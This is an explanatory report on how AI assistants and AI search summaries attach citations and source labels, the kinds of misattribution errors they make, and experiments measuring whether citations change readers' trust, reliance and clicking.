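# How source labels on AI answers affect trust and misattribution

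## What source labels on AI answers are and how they can mislead

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, and the AI summaries above Google's search results, answer questions with text that a language model writes on the spot. Most of them also mark that text with numbers, links, the names or logos of news organisations and, in some products, badges that show how a third party rates a source. Any such mark is a source label, and the organisation it names is the cited outlet. The companies that build these systems want source labels to let readers check an answer and to make them trust it more. Google tells developers that citations "build user trust", and OpenAI's developer guide, *Citation formatting*, opens with the same point.

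In 2025 a BBC evaluator asked ChatGPT, "Should I worry about the bird flu?" The answer said in part, citing a BBC article, that Shropshire and parts of Dorset had set up prevention zones where owners had to keep poultry indoors. The article didn't say this. The whole of England, Scotland and Wales was a prevention zone, and Shropshire had no order to keep birds indoors that day. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) lists this as the first of many examples of errors. It draws on the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), for which 22 public broadcasters tested four assistants and found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. The link in the bird-flu answer was genuine, so readers had to open the article to notice that it didn't support the claim.

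### How an answer gets its labels

*Search Engines in the AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. A user types a question, and a retrieval system, which may be an ordinary search engine, finds pages likely to hold parts of the answer. The software puts the question and the text of those pages into one long prompt and instructs the language model to write an answer from them. The answer includes citations, each linking a statement to the page or pages that should support it. In Google's version for developers, the model also decides first whether a search would help and writes the search queries itself.

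The links can arrive at two different moments, and Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, name the methods accordingly.

In generation-time citation, the model cites sources as it writes. In the method OpenAI's guide describes, each page or passage in the prompt carries a short code, such as "block5". After a sentence that draws on a passage, the model writes a marker containing its code, which ordinary software then turns into a link for the reader. Because the model generates the marker, the citation can be wrong like any other text it writes. OpenAI's sample instructions forbid inventing codes or line numbers. According to the guide, unfamiliar marker formats lead to citation errors, especially when the model's reasoning budget is small. An optional instruction in the guide would have the model draw more than half of its citations from widely recognised,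 authoritative outlets. A developer who includes that instruction partly determines the mix of sources cited before anyone asks a question.

Post-hoc citation adds links to a draft that is already written. *Generative summaries for search results*, a Google US patent, describes one way to do this, though a patent doesn't prove that Google uses the method today. The system selects a portion of the draft, such as a sentence, and a candidate page, which may be one the model read or the top result of a new search for the sentence itself. An encoder model turns the sentence and the candidate's text into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. If the distance between the two embeddings is below a threshold, the system counts the sentence as verified and attaches the link. Otherwise, it tries another page or leaves the sentence without a link.

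The patent also covers a model that writes its summary from the question alone, with no pages in the prompt. The links then lead to pages the model did not use to write the summary. That is not necessarily bad for readers, who may care more about whether a page confirms the answer than whether the answer came from it. But a page can be close in meaning to a sentence without supporting it. A distance measure may well rate "Shropshire has ordered poultry indoors" and "Shropshire has not ordered poultry indoors" as close, because they concern the same subject in almost the same words.

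Neither method is better overall. Saxena and colleagues found a consistent trade-off between coverage (how much of an answer carries citations) and the correctness of those citations, and retrieval quality mattered most with both methods. Commercial products may also combine the two methods. Google's *AI features and your website* tells site owners that its models identify more supporting pages "while responses are being generated", so some links are added after the answer has begun.

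Even when a language model is given the right page, it may draw a sentence from the large amount of information it retained from training. Venkit and colleagues point out that developers have had limited success in making models write only from the documents in the prompt. Google's patent presents this as a benefit. It says a summary may include material that is in none of the retrieved pages and that the model supplies from its "world knowledge". A source marker looks the same whether or not the sentence before it came from the cited page.

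*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examined what makes a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, place a source marker. The study used activation patching, which replaces selected internal signals during a run to see which of them change the output. The components that governed citing relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same names appeared in the sentence and in the source. The study covered only one small model on short factual questions, and larger models may do better. But the finding fits the bird-flu case fairly well, because an article about bird flu in Britain shares many names with a false sentence about bird flu in Britain.

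### The kinds of label

The numbered citation is the most exact of the labels. It looks like a scholarly footnote, and readers will take it to mean that the cited page supports the sentence, but little data lies behind it. Google gives the example of a two-sentence answer to the question of who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One record links the first sentence to an Al Jazeera page, and another links the second to UEFA's site. Each record holds the page's address, its title, and the start and end positions of the cited text in the answer. It has no field for the passage on the page that supports the sentence.

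An AI answer may not be based on the pages in its link cards, the boxes or lists beside or beneath it that look like a bibliography. xAI, which makes the Grok models, notes that when a developer turns inline citations off, the remaining list contains only sources the model encountered during its search, with no connection to any sentence. The European broadcasters found the same problem with Perplexity, which listed 19 addresses under an answer about the Myanmar earthquake but referred to only three. Under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, it listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT, including pieces on the abolition of first-class train seats and a 2012 mumps outbreak.

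An AI answer can also name an outlet in the running text, as in "according to CBC News". This is the strongest claim of any label, because it states outright that the outlet reported something. It also has the least technical support, since the model can generate the phrase like any other text, with no marker or link. Gemini's answer about the Los Angeles fires credited CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, three times, but none of its five links led to CBC. CBC's evaluators could not find the specific statements in CBC's own output, except in interviews with experts.

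A logo or icon is much vaguer than a label in words. In Google's patent, a page's icon may appear right after the sentence the page verifies, and several icons may follow one sentence. Readers can recognise the outlet at a glance, but the icon doesn't show how the outlet relates to the answer. It could mean that the information came from the outlet, that the outlet agrees with the answer, or that the outlet is a partner of the AI company.

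A rating badge shows how somebody judged an outlet's general record before the answer existed. A high rating for the BBC would therefore have been as correct beside the false sentence about Shropshire as beside a true one. Badges are easy to confuse with the confidence labels the patent also describes, which take the form of green, orange or red shading, or the words "high confidence". The system itself produces these labels, and can base them on the model's own confidence, the number of pages that match a sentence, and its rating of how trustworthy those pages are.

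### Four errors

Four errors deserve separate treatment, because a check that catches one of them will miss another.

The most ordinary-looking misleading label links to a real page that does not support the claim. Gemini wrote that Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items" and cited a White House document, but the document presented the tariffs as punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. ChatGPT gave exact figures for Chinese exports that appear in neither of the two pages it cited. Software that tests whether links work will not catch these errors, and neither will a reader who only glances at the address. Such errors are also frequent. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) judged in *Verified Misguidance* that 30.6% of 761,495 citations distorted their source.

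An invented page is easier to catch, because a reader who clicks the link will find that the page doesn't exist. Gemini linked to articles by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that had never existed. NRK's evaluators worried that readers who found a dead link on a polarising subject would conclude that NRK had quietly deleted its coverage. ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on the European Union's enlargement goals for 2040, but neither the article nor any official policy of that name exists.

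The third kind of error credits a genuine statement to the wrong source. Copilot credited "an analysis by ZDFheute", a German news service, with the finding that climate change had raised the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles. ZDF had only reported the claim, which came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Perplexity likewise introduced material with "According to RTBF", although the Belgian broadcaster had taken almost all of it from news agencies. Readers who check the fact will find that it is accurate, so they will have little reason to doubt the source named.

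Finally, an AI answer can credit a real outlet with a statement it never made. Gemini listed SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster, among the critics who argue that Viktor Orbán has undermined democratic institutions in Hungary. SVT had expressed no such opinion, and its evaluator called the answer "deeply troubling". ChatGPT credited RTBF with the view that Trump's methods for setting tariffs were "simplistic" and "flawed", words that RTBF itself had not used. Many readers will agree with both opinions, but the false attributions are still a problem for broadcasters with a duty of impartiality.

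Both of these last errors are misattribution by the system, because the answer itself credits a statement to a source that did not make it. The bird-flu answer is harder to classify because its wording allows two readings. If the citation means only "see this page", the error is an unsupported citation. If a reader takes it to mean that the BBC reported the housing order, the reader attributes an invented statement to the BBC.

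An answer can also avoid all four errors and still be false. ProPublica's *How Google And AI Nearly Made A Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026) describes reporters' investigation of Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, a Texas company whose website claimed more than 850 employees and six global oil storage hubs. The company is legally registered, but its phone numbers were dead, its executives had left no trace online, and the site's code contained a leftover message from an AI website builder. Google's AI summary still presented the company as real and said it had recently won an award that its website claimed. Comparing the summary with the website would have revealed no discrepancy.

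### What readers may conclude

Suppose a woman who keeps hens reads a ChatGPT answer that cites the BBC and says she must shut her birds in. She may believe that the statement is true, that the BBC wrote it, or that the BBC approved it, perhaps because she assumes the BBC has a contract with OpenAI and checks what appears under its name. Source confusion is the mistaken belief that an organisation wrote or issued something, and endorsement confusion is the mistaken belief that it approved, sponsored or is affiliated with it. Both terms come from trademark law.

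A reader can hold one of these beliefs without the other. She may know that a machine wrote the sentence and still believe it because it links to the BBC. Or she may think the BBC wrote it but disbelieve it because she knows the local rules, in which case she avoids the error but loses some respect for the BBC. A study that measures only whether people believed the answer will miss this second outcome, which matters most to the outlet.

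Readers can also misattribute a sentence that has no label. Perplexity's answer about Vladimir Putin named five of his children without citing anything for that passage, and CBC's evaluator thought people might credit the claim to CBC because CBC links came later in the same answer. Yezza and colleagues make the general point that readers are liable to attribute opinions an assistant adds in its own voice to whichever organisation the answer cites elsewhere. Comparing citations with the cited pages will not detect this error, because the reader makes it.

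Trust is also different from reliance. Most studies measure trust by asking people to rate how far they believe an answer, while reliance is how far they act on it, whether or not it is correct. The hen keeper might rate the answer four out of seven and still shut the birds in, because doing so is easy, or rate it six and still ring the council first. Higher trust is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. A useful label would raise reliance on correct answers and lower it on wrong ones. To find out whether a label does that, researchers need to show people both kinds of answer and watch what they do.

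No single kind of evidence covers all this. Audits compare answers with the pages they cite and can establish how often labels are wrong, but they involve no readers. In experiments, comparable groups see the same answer with or without a label, so the difference between the groups is the label's effect, at least for those people and those answers. Opinion surveys reach far more of the public and record what people say they believe and do, which may differ from what they actually do. Court cases document what happened to a particular person or publisher and who was held responsible, but the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of errors. Trademark surveys come closest to measuring the hen keeper's second and third beliefs. Researchers ask people who they think made or approved a thing, then subtract the share who give the same wrong answer when the disputed feature is absent.

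## Experiments on whether citations make people trust an answer

Between March and August 2024, three research teams showed people AI answers with and without citations, and all three found that people think better of an answer with them. The gain is small and seems to depend little on the quality of the links, mostly because few people look at them. The effect is different when people have to use the answer. In the one experiment that deliberately included wrong answers, links made people somewhat less likely to repeat the mistake.

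### Answers to people's own questions

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues recruited 303 people on 13 March 2024 through Prolific, a website that supplies paid volunteers for research. Each participant typed in ten questions of their choice, and ChatGPT, running GPT-4, answered each in no more than three sentences. Participants rated their trust in each answer on a slider from 1 to 10. About a third saw no citations, a third saw one with each answer, and a third saw five with each. Among those who saw citations, 110 got "valid" ones, which were links that a web search had found for their answer, and 87 got "random" ones, which were links from earlier participants' questions.

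Answers with no citation scored 7.73 on average, answers with one citation scored 8.10, and answers with five scored 8.17. The researchers had expected answers with five citations to score higher than answers with one, but the difference of 0.07 could easily be due to chance. They suggest that a single citation may be enough to satisfy people.

They also ran a linear regression to estimate the effect of citations while holding constant age, gender, education, race, politics, place of residence and familiarity with ChatGPT. Citations raised a rating by 0.394 points, and random citations lowered it by 0.268 points. Ratings had a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 2.3 points, so the gain from citations was about a sixth of a standard deviation. This is a small shift, and people already gave uncited answers nearly 8 out of 10.

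Both estimates are statistically significant by the usual test, but the margins of error are probably too narrow. About 300 people gave roughly ten ratings each, and someone who rates one answer generously will tend to do the same for the next, but the regression treats the 3,040 ratings as if each came from a different person. This matters most for the comparison between valid and random citations, which is based on groups of 110 and 87 people.

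The valid citations may not support the answers they accompany. ChatGPT wrote each answer without them, and the researchers' software then sent the finished answer to Google's search engine and attached the top result, or the top five, as citations. This is post-hoc citation without the step in Google's patent that compares each page with the sentence it is meant to support. The top result will nearly always support an answer about the distance from the earth to the moon, but for a question about economic policy it may only be about the same subject. So the experiment compares links that are probably on topic with links that are almost certainly off topic. It does not test the error in the BBC's bird-flu example, where a page on exactly the right subject fails to support the claim. The search also made cited answers appear slightly later than uncited ones, and nobody knows whether the delay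 affected the ratings.

The second design choice matters more. Each citation was a bare numeral, with no title or outlet name. Valid and random links looked identical unless a participant moved the mouse over the numeral, which displayed the page's address. Participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had a citation (9.77%), so they rated the rest without being able to tell how good the links were.

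The 9.77% is a generous measure of checking, because participants who hovered over a citation saw only the address and may not have opened the page. Some hovers may also have been accidental. In the five-citation group, 59 of 101 people checked at least once, compared with 24 of 96 in the one-citation group, but a row of five numerals is also easier to hover over by accident.

### Whether random citations raised trust

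Ding and colleagues write in the published abstract that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". Other researchers usually cite the finding this way, but the paper's results support it less strongly than the abstract suggests.

Citations raised trust by 0.394 points in the regression and randomness lowered it by 0.268, which leaves random citations about 0.13 points better than none. The team reports no test of that difference, and it could easily be due to chance, since each estimate has a standard error (roughly, how far chance might throw it off) of about 0.09. They did test uncited answers against random-citation answers whose citations participants had checked. The checked answers scored 7.55 and the uncited ones 7.73. If checking a random citation had the same effect on trust as having no citation, a gap at least that large would still turn up 38% of the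 time.

Most of these results fit the explanation that a numbered citation raises trust as long as participants don't check the source, and that those who check and find an irrelevant link go back to trusting the answer about as much as an uncited one. If so, the abstract's claim holds for the large majority of answers, which participants did not check, but not for the ones they did.

But the account can't explain the size of the penalty for random citations. If participants checked one random citation in ten, and the answers they checked scored about 0.6 points below answers with valid citations, the average for the whole random group would fall by about 0.06 points. The regression estimate is 0.27. Addresses that nobody saw can't account for the difference. Lasting suspicion doesn't explain it either, because participants who uncovered a random link did not give lower ratings to later answers.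 The most likely explanation is that the 87 people with random citations were, by chance, slightly harsher judges than the 110 with valid ones. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of random citations, and the better-supported result is that unread citations raise trust by a few tenths of a point.

The abstract also reports a significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations. This result comes from a regression that shows a correlation between lower ratings and more checking, not that checking causes distrust. People who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it, as Ding and colleagues predicted.

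Later papers have stated the claim even more strongly. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, cites the experiment as evidence that users who verify mismatched sources "report sharply lower trust". Trust among those users dropped from about 8.1 to 7.55, roughly the level among people who saw no citations.

Letting participants choose their own questions made the experiment more realistic but the results harder to interpret. Participants trusted answers to political questions 0.31 points more than others, and answers to factual questions 0.37 points more. The team suspects that people phrase political questions to suit the views they already hold. Participants may also have already known the answers to some of their factual questions. Nobody recorded whether ChatGPT's answers were correct, so the results can't show whether the extra trust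 people placed in answers with citations was justified.

### The same text with and without links

A week after that experiment, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) began a much larger one that avoided the problem of differing questions. Its 4,927 participants matched the US adult population in gender and ethnicity and, slightly less closely, in age. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance so that they could not choose their tests after seeing the data.

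All participants saw the same nine queries. Five were about policy debates: whether gun control leads to more or less crime, whether universal healthcare would be good for Americans' health, whether immigration takes or creates jobs, whether civilian oversight of police affects crime, and whether taxing the wealthy raises revenue. The other four were about fighting inflation, jobs replaced by AI, how often adults need vaccines, and the harmful effects of climate change. Li and Aral collected Google's AI answers to these queries in January 2024 and did not change the wording.

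The presentation of the answers differed between groups. One group of 814 people saw the answers with the links removed, and another group of 785 saw them with clickable links. Three more groups saw the unlinked text with one addition each, either an explanation of how AI search works, coloured highlights showing how certain each statement was, or a line giving the share of users who found such answers helpful. The last group saw the text laid out as an ordinary search result, and the researchers told them that AI had not written it.

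Participants rated how much they agreed, from 1 to 7, that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The trust score is the average of the five ratings, with the bias rating reversed. Participants also said whether they would share the answer with an interested friend.

Links raised the trust score by 0.091 points and willingness to share by 0.121, both very small effects. The gain in trust is less than a tenth of a standard deviation and about half as large as the one Ding and colleagues found. Still, only links, of the four added features, raised trust on average. The certainty highlights lowered it by 0.157 points, even though some of them marked statements as well supported. Explanations made no difference.

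By the standard calculation, gains as large as those seen with links would appear by chance less than one time in a thousand. Li and Aral also ran a tougher check. They randomly reshuffled which group each participant belonged to 500 times, and a difference as large as the real one appeared 3% of the time for trust and 4.4% for sharing. The two methods probably differ because each person gave nine ratings, as in the smaller experiment. Both results are below the conventional 5% threshold, though not by much. The evidence is weaker for the headline finding that people trust AI answers less than search results with identical wording. That difference was 0.043 points, and reshuffling produced one as large 27% of the time.

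The researchers then tested faulty links. For seven of the nine queries, they prepared a second version of the answer with one link replaced. The new link was broken in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in two. Everyone in the links group saw three answers with a faulty link and four without, so each person served as their own comparison. A faulty link lowered the trust score by 0.021 points and willingness to share by 0.008, and neither difference was statistically significant. The result was the same when the researchers analysed broken and irrelevant links separately.

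The null result is informative because the margin of error is narrow. The data are compatible with a penalty of up to roughly 0.05 points, which would still leave an answer with one faulty link more trusted than an answer with no links. In the abstract, Li and Aral make the broader claim that links raise trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated". But they replaced only one link per answer and left any others alone. This shows that people don't notice or don't mind one bad link, which is a realistic case. People might put less trust in an answer whose citations are all invented, at least if they are among the minority who click on several.

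The researchers had to leave out the other two queries because Google's answers were already faulty. One of these answers, on fighting inflation, included measures for fighting *deflation*, such as cutting taxes and raising government spending, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". A reader who noticed the article's title could have caught the mistake. Yet inflation was one of the three topics where links significantly raised both trust and willingness to share. So in at least one case, Google's real links made people trust a wrong answer more.

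The other two topics where links helped were jobs replaced by AI and civilian oversight of police. Links made no significant difference for gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. A separate test suggested that the effect on trust did vary by topic, and that the differences weren't just a result of splitting the data nine ways. For willingness to share, the variation could have been due to chance.

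It's not obvious what the three topics with null results, gun control, immigration and vaccines, have in common. People may have had firmer opinions about guns and immigration than about police oversight boards, and so been less influenced by citations. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked participants which responses they found more trustworthy and measured how various kinds of explanation changed that judgement. Source attribution had the strongest positive effect, but only for factual and technical questions, and participants largely ignored it for subjective ones. This fits the null results for gun control and immigration but not the one for vaccines, since how often an adult needs a booster is a factual question.

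Links raised trust more among participants without a college degree, those who didn't work in technology, and Democrats (compared with Republicans). Republicans had trusted the unlinked AI answers more to begin with, so links may have had less room to raise their trust. These findings are weaker than the main one because the researchers estimated them from smaller subgroups. For example, only about 210 people in the links group were Republican or leaned Republican.

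How often people used AI made no significant difference to the effect of links. In the 2024 sample, 32% had never used an AI search engine, but the public has seen far more AI answers since then. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran 24,000 queries in 243 countries and found that Google's AI answers spread from 7 countries to 229 between 2024 and 2025. If frequent users in 2024 were no more resistant to links than beginners, familiarity alone probably hasn't weakened the effect, though nobody has repeated the experiment.

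### Links beside wrong answers

Neither of these experiments recorded whether people adopted the answers they rated. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked people to answer a question themselves using the AI's answer.

In August 2024 the researchers gave 308 American adults eight questions each, with two possible answers per question, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The questions came from children's books of surprising facts, and the researchers kept only those that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. With each question, participants saw a response from Theta, an AI system the researchers had invented so that they could control what it wrote. Half of the responses were wrong, half included an explanation (a paragraph of supporting detail), and half included three clickable sources.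 Each participant saw all eight combinations once. Participants then gave their own answer, said how confident they were in it, and rated how well Theta had justified its response. They could click on the sources but not search the web.

The table gives the share of participants whose final answer matched Theta's.

| What came with Theta's answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
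| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The figures in the right-hand column are high because of the choice of questions. On a question that most people get wrong, the wrong answer looks more plausible, so people accept it readily.

When Theta's answers came without an explanation, adding sources led people to follow it more often when it was right and 10 percentage points less often when it was wrong. Explanations made people agree with Theta more whether it was right or wrong. This is the best evidence so far that citations can help people accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, as their designers hope.

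This effect was limited, however. Two thirds of participants still adopted the wrong answer when they had sources that could correct it. Commercial assistants also rarely give only a one-sentence answer with links, so the bottom row of the table is closest to what people see in practice. In that row, 76.9% adopted the wrong answer, compared with 78.2% when Theta gave a bare answer, so the sources did little more than cancel out the persuasive effect of the explanation.

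The benefit also came largely from the minority of participants who clicked on a source. Of the 308 participants, 189 never did. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't click and 19.5% for people who had no sources. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

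Contradictions in Theta's own text reduced agreement with its wrong answers about as much as sources did. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered yes and then put the country's population at 213 million out of South America's 430 million, which is about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the responses that contradicted themselves, against 83.3% of the other wrong responses with explanations. This may be because readers can spot a contradiction without opening a source.

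Sources made people less likely to adopt wrong answers, but they also made people think better of those answers. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised the average rating of how well it justified the answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. Participants' confidence in their own final answer rose from 4.92 to 5.43. Some had read a source and rightly rejected Theta's answer, but 68% had accepted it, so much of this confidence was misplaced. Had Kim and colleagues collected only ratings, they would have concluded that sources make people more credulous, but the same participants' behaviour in the same session suggests the opposite.

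### Why the results differ

This difference between ratings and behaviour explains much of the apparent conflict with Li and Aral, who recorded opinions, stated intentions, clicks and time spent on each answer. Both teams found that links improve people's opinions of an answer, even a wrong one. Only Kim's team also recorded whether people adopted the answer.

The links also differed. Kim and colleagues took theirs from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found that all of them were real and relevant and tended to be accurate, so a participant who clicked would usually find the right answer. They warn that broken or junk links presumably wouldn't help and could do harm by making a response look more trustworthy. The faulty-link test in the larger experiment suggests something similar.

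The task also matters, because people can check a question about Brazil's population in a few seconds on a page of figures, but no single page settles whether gun control reduces crime. Someone who is only rating an answer to the gun control question has little reason to open a source. Neither team paid participants more for being right, so the difference between the studies probably comes from whether checking could give a clear result.

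Another difference is that each participant saw some of Theta's responses with sources and some without, so a missing source stood out. One participant called it "a red flag", and 29 wrote that they had gone against Theta because it gave no sources. In the larger experiment, each person saw links on every answer or on none, so nobody could make that comparison. People who use a single assistant that nearly always adds links are closer to the situation in the larger experiment, and missing links rarely serve as a warning to them.

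These experiments don't show what happens in the worst realistic case, when a wrong answer comes with a link that doesn't support it. Sohn and colleagues came closest to testing this, in a pilot presented at a workshop in November 2025. Participants saw quiz answers, half of them wrong, with either a matching source or a working link to an unrelated page. When the answers were worded without any doubt, participants adopted 63.3% of those with matching sources and 60.0% of those with unrelated ones. When they had opened the source, they adopted 58% and 16%. The pattern is plausible, since people would notice that a link is unrelated only if they opened it. But the pilot had six participants. Its published figures also imply that they adopted nearly every answer whose unrelated link they left unopened, but only about 62% of those whose matching link they left unopened. There is no obvious reason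 for unopened links to produce such a gap, so the figures are too noisy to rely on.

Trust can also fall without a clear change in reliance. In *PaperTrail* (2026), researchers built a tool that shows each claim in an AI answer about scholarly papers beside the evidence for it. The 26 participants trusted the language model less with this tool than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that participants may have doubted the model while trusting the tool, and that participants short of time did little editing of the model's output. With only 26 people, the study could also have missed a modest change in reliance.

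### Why a citation might raise trust

Ding and colleagues offer two explanations for why citations could increase trust. The first is social proof, the psychologist Robert Cialdini's term for people's tendency to treat other people's behaviour or approval as evidence. A citation would then work like an endorsement, because an outside source appears to agree with the AI. The second is that citations give people the chance to check an answer. The philosopher Annette Baier described trust as a willingness not to monitor someone, and the team reasons that people find it easier to trust what they could monitor. For example, a car owner may trust a garage more because it lets customers watch repairs, even if the owner never watches one.

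Their own results fit poorly with social proof as an explanation. If a citation counts as an endorsement, five should count for more than one, but they didn't. Participants who saw only a numeral also didn't know who was endorsing the answer. Social proof does affect how people rate AI answers when it is explicit. Li and Aral added lines stating what percentage of users had found AI answers on the topic helpful, and answers with a low percentage scored 0.213 points below answers with a high one. If the two versions appeared about equally often, a high percentage added roughly 0.12 points compared with no line at all, slightly more than links did. Bare numerals are therefore a poor way to convey other people's approval. A familiar outlet's name might convey it much better, which experiments that show the name can test.

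The explanation that people trust cited answers because they could check them fits more of the evidence. It explains why citations raise trust even though participants leave more than nine in ten of them unexamined, and why one citation raises trust as much as five. It also fits the complaints of Theta's users, one of whom wrote, "Without being able to verify info, my gut was my best answer." The *PaperTrail* result is harder to explain this way, because that tool made checking far easier yet lowered trust. But the tool also showed people the model's mistakes, and seeing them may have outweighed any reassurance.

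Li and Aral favour a third explanation, which they call a "veneer of rigor". People associate footnotes and links with careful writing, so an answer that has them looks careful. This would explain why one faulty link did not reduce trust, and perhaps why links had more effect on people without a college degree, if they have had less practice checking references. It would also explain why Theta's participants rated a wrong one-sentence answer as better justified when three web addresses appeared beneath it, though most participants opened none of them.

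These experiments can't show whether citations raise trust by making an answer look rigorous or by giving readers a chance to check it. Every citation in them both looked like a reference and let the reader find out something about the source. An experiment could separate the two effects by adding a group that sees ordinary footnote numbers with no way to follow them. If trust rose by the same amount in that group, appearance alone would explain the rise. If trust didn't rise, people would be responding to the chance to check, and a company that let its links break would risk losing more trust.

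An earlier, smaller study by Kim and colleagues also suggests a more charitable explanation. They watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and one participant assumed that the system gave its answer because the information was in the cited source. Someone who believes this has a sensible reason to trust cited answers more, since a model that has read a relevant page is more likely to be right than one working from memory. But the belief would have been false in the experiment where participants asked their own questions, because the search for links began after ChatGPT had finished writing. It would also be false for any other product that adds links afterwards.

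This last explanation has the most serious consequences for publishers. When an answer turns out to be wrong, a reader who thinks it merely looked careful will blame the AI company, but one who thinks it came from the cited page may blame the page. None of the three teams asked participants whose statement they thought they were reading, so their results can't show how many people think this way.

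## Experiments on how sources are displayed and whether readers check them

Most people in the experiments above never opened a source. Browsing records show that people open even fewer sources at home, though they may care more about the questions they ask there. Experiments with page layouts that make sources easier to see have had mixed success in getting people to open more of them.

### How often people click outside the laboratory

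In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 adults who had agreed to install tracking software. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that people clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

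The 1% is approximate. The software recorded which pages people visited but not which links they clicked, so the researchers ran every search again in April and counted a click if the person's next page matched one of the first three links in the new summary. They missed clicks on sources after the third and on sources that Google had replaced since March. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, they also credited a visit to the summary if the page appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, so they counted some clicks on ordinary results as clicks on the summary.

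The gap between 8% and 15% could also reflect the kind of search, because Google adds summaries more often to questions and long queries. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) ruled this out with a randomised experiment. Its 1,065 participants installed a browser extension for two weeks, which hid Google's AI summaries from some of them. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for those whose summaries were hidden. Hiding the summaries didn't make people any less satisfied with their searches. So people who read an AI summary ignore its links and also visit fewer of the websites below it.

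Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed American households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. People visited an outside website from 5.4% of their ChatGPT sessions (a session is roughly one conversation) and from 31.1% of their Google searches. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% never followed a link from it in those ten months. For July 2025 the researchers could also count individual messages, 1.3% of which led to a visit. Many of those messages probably asked for a draft or a calculation, and ChatGPT answers some questions without searching the web. The rate for answers with links must therefore be higher than 1.3%, but these records don't show how much higher.

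Clicking varied with what people were doing. When a household's other browsing around the session was mostly on sites for software developers, 13.6% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit. The figure was 12.9% for academic research sites and among the lowest for reference sites such as encyclopedias. This is probably because a programmer often needs the documentation itself, while someone looking up a fact can stop at the answer.

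Laboratory rates are several times higher. Ding and colleagues' participants hovered over a citation on 9.77% of the answers that had one. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students used nine real assistants and judged the accuracy of each answer. ChatGPT's sources got the most attention, with hover and click rates of about 22% and 12%. Unlike most people at home, the students had a reason to check the sources, but they still didn't hover over or click most of them.

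### Four ways to lay out the sources

Jiangen He and Jiqun Liu, information scientists in the United States, ran two experiments to test whether a better display would change this, both using the same four layouts. The collapsible list puts small clickable source markers in the text and has a button that opens the full list of sources. Hover cards show a box describing the source when the reader moves the cursor over a marker. The footer list shows all the boxes beneath the answer, like a bibliography. The aligned sidebar always shows them beside the text, each level with the sentence it supports. Every box gives the page's title, its website and a short excerpt.

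In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), 394 American adults each used one of these layouts or a version with no sources. They asked a live AI system at least four questions about universal healthcare, stricter regulation of social media, or the clinical use of gene editing that children would inherit, all contested policies. They then wrote an essay of at least 50 words. Participants rated their knowledge, interest and agreement before and after.

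In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) repeated the task with 372 people and dropped the version without sources. This time everyone first watched a video on how to use their layout and had to cite at least four sources before submitting their essay. The table gives averages per person.

| Layout | Hovers over source boxes, 2025 | Hovers over source boxes, 2026 | Times people opened a source, 2026 | Seconds spent reading sources, 2026 |
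|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 3.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 |
| Hover cards | 5.2 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 |
| Footer list | 26.7 | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 |
| Aligned sidebar | 24.0 | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 |

The footer and the sidebar drew at least four times as many hovers as the other layouts in both experiments. Some of these hovers may not reflect attention, since a cursor moving down the page will cross a big box whether or not the person is reading it. People with the other layouts also hovered more over the small markers in the text. Adding both kinds of hover for 2026 makes the gap much smaller, with about 23 or 24 per person for the collapsible list and hover cards, 36 for the footer and 41 for the sidebar.

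Opening a source is better evidence of checking, and the layouts rank differently on that measure. People opened the most sources with the collapsible list, which shows the least. They had to click to find out what a source was, and some then read it. People opened the fewest with hover cards in both experiments, probably because the title and excerpt satisfied their curiosity. Essays contained about 5.4 citations with every layout. People with hover cards opened 1.2 sources on average, so roughly four of the citations in each of their essays were to pages the writer had never opened.

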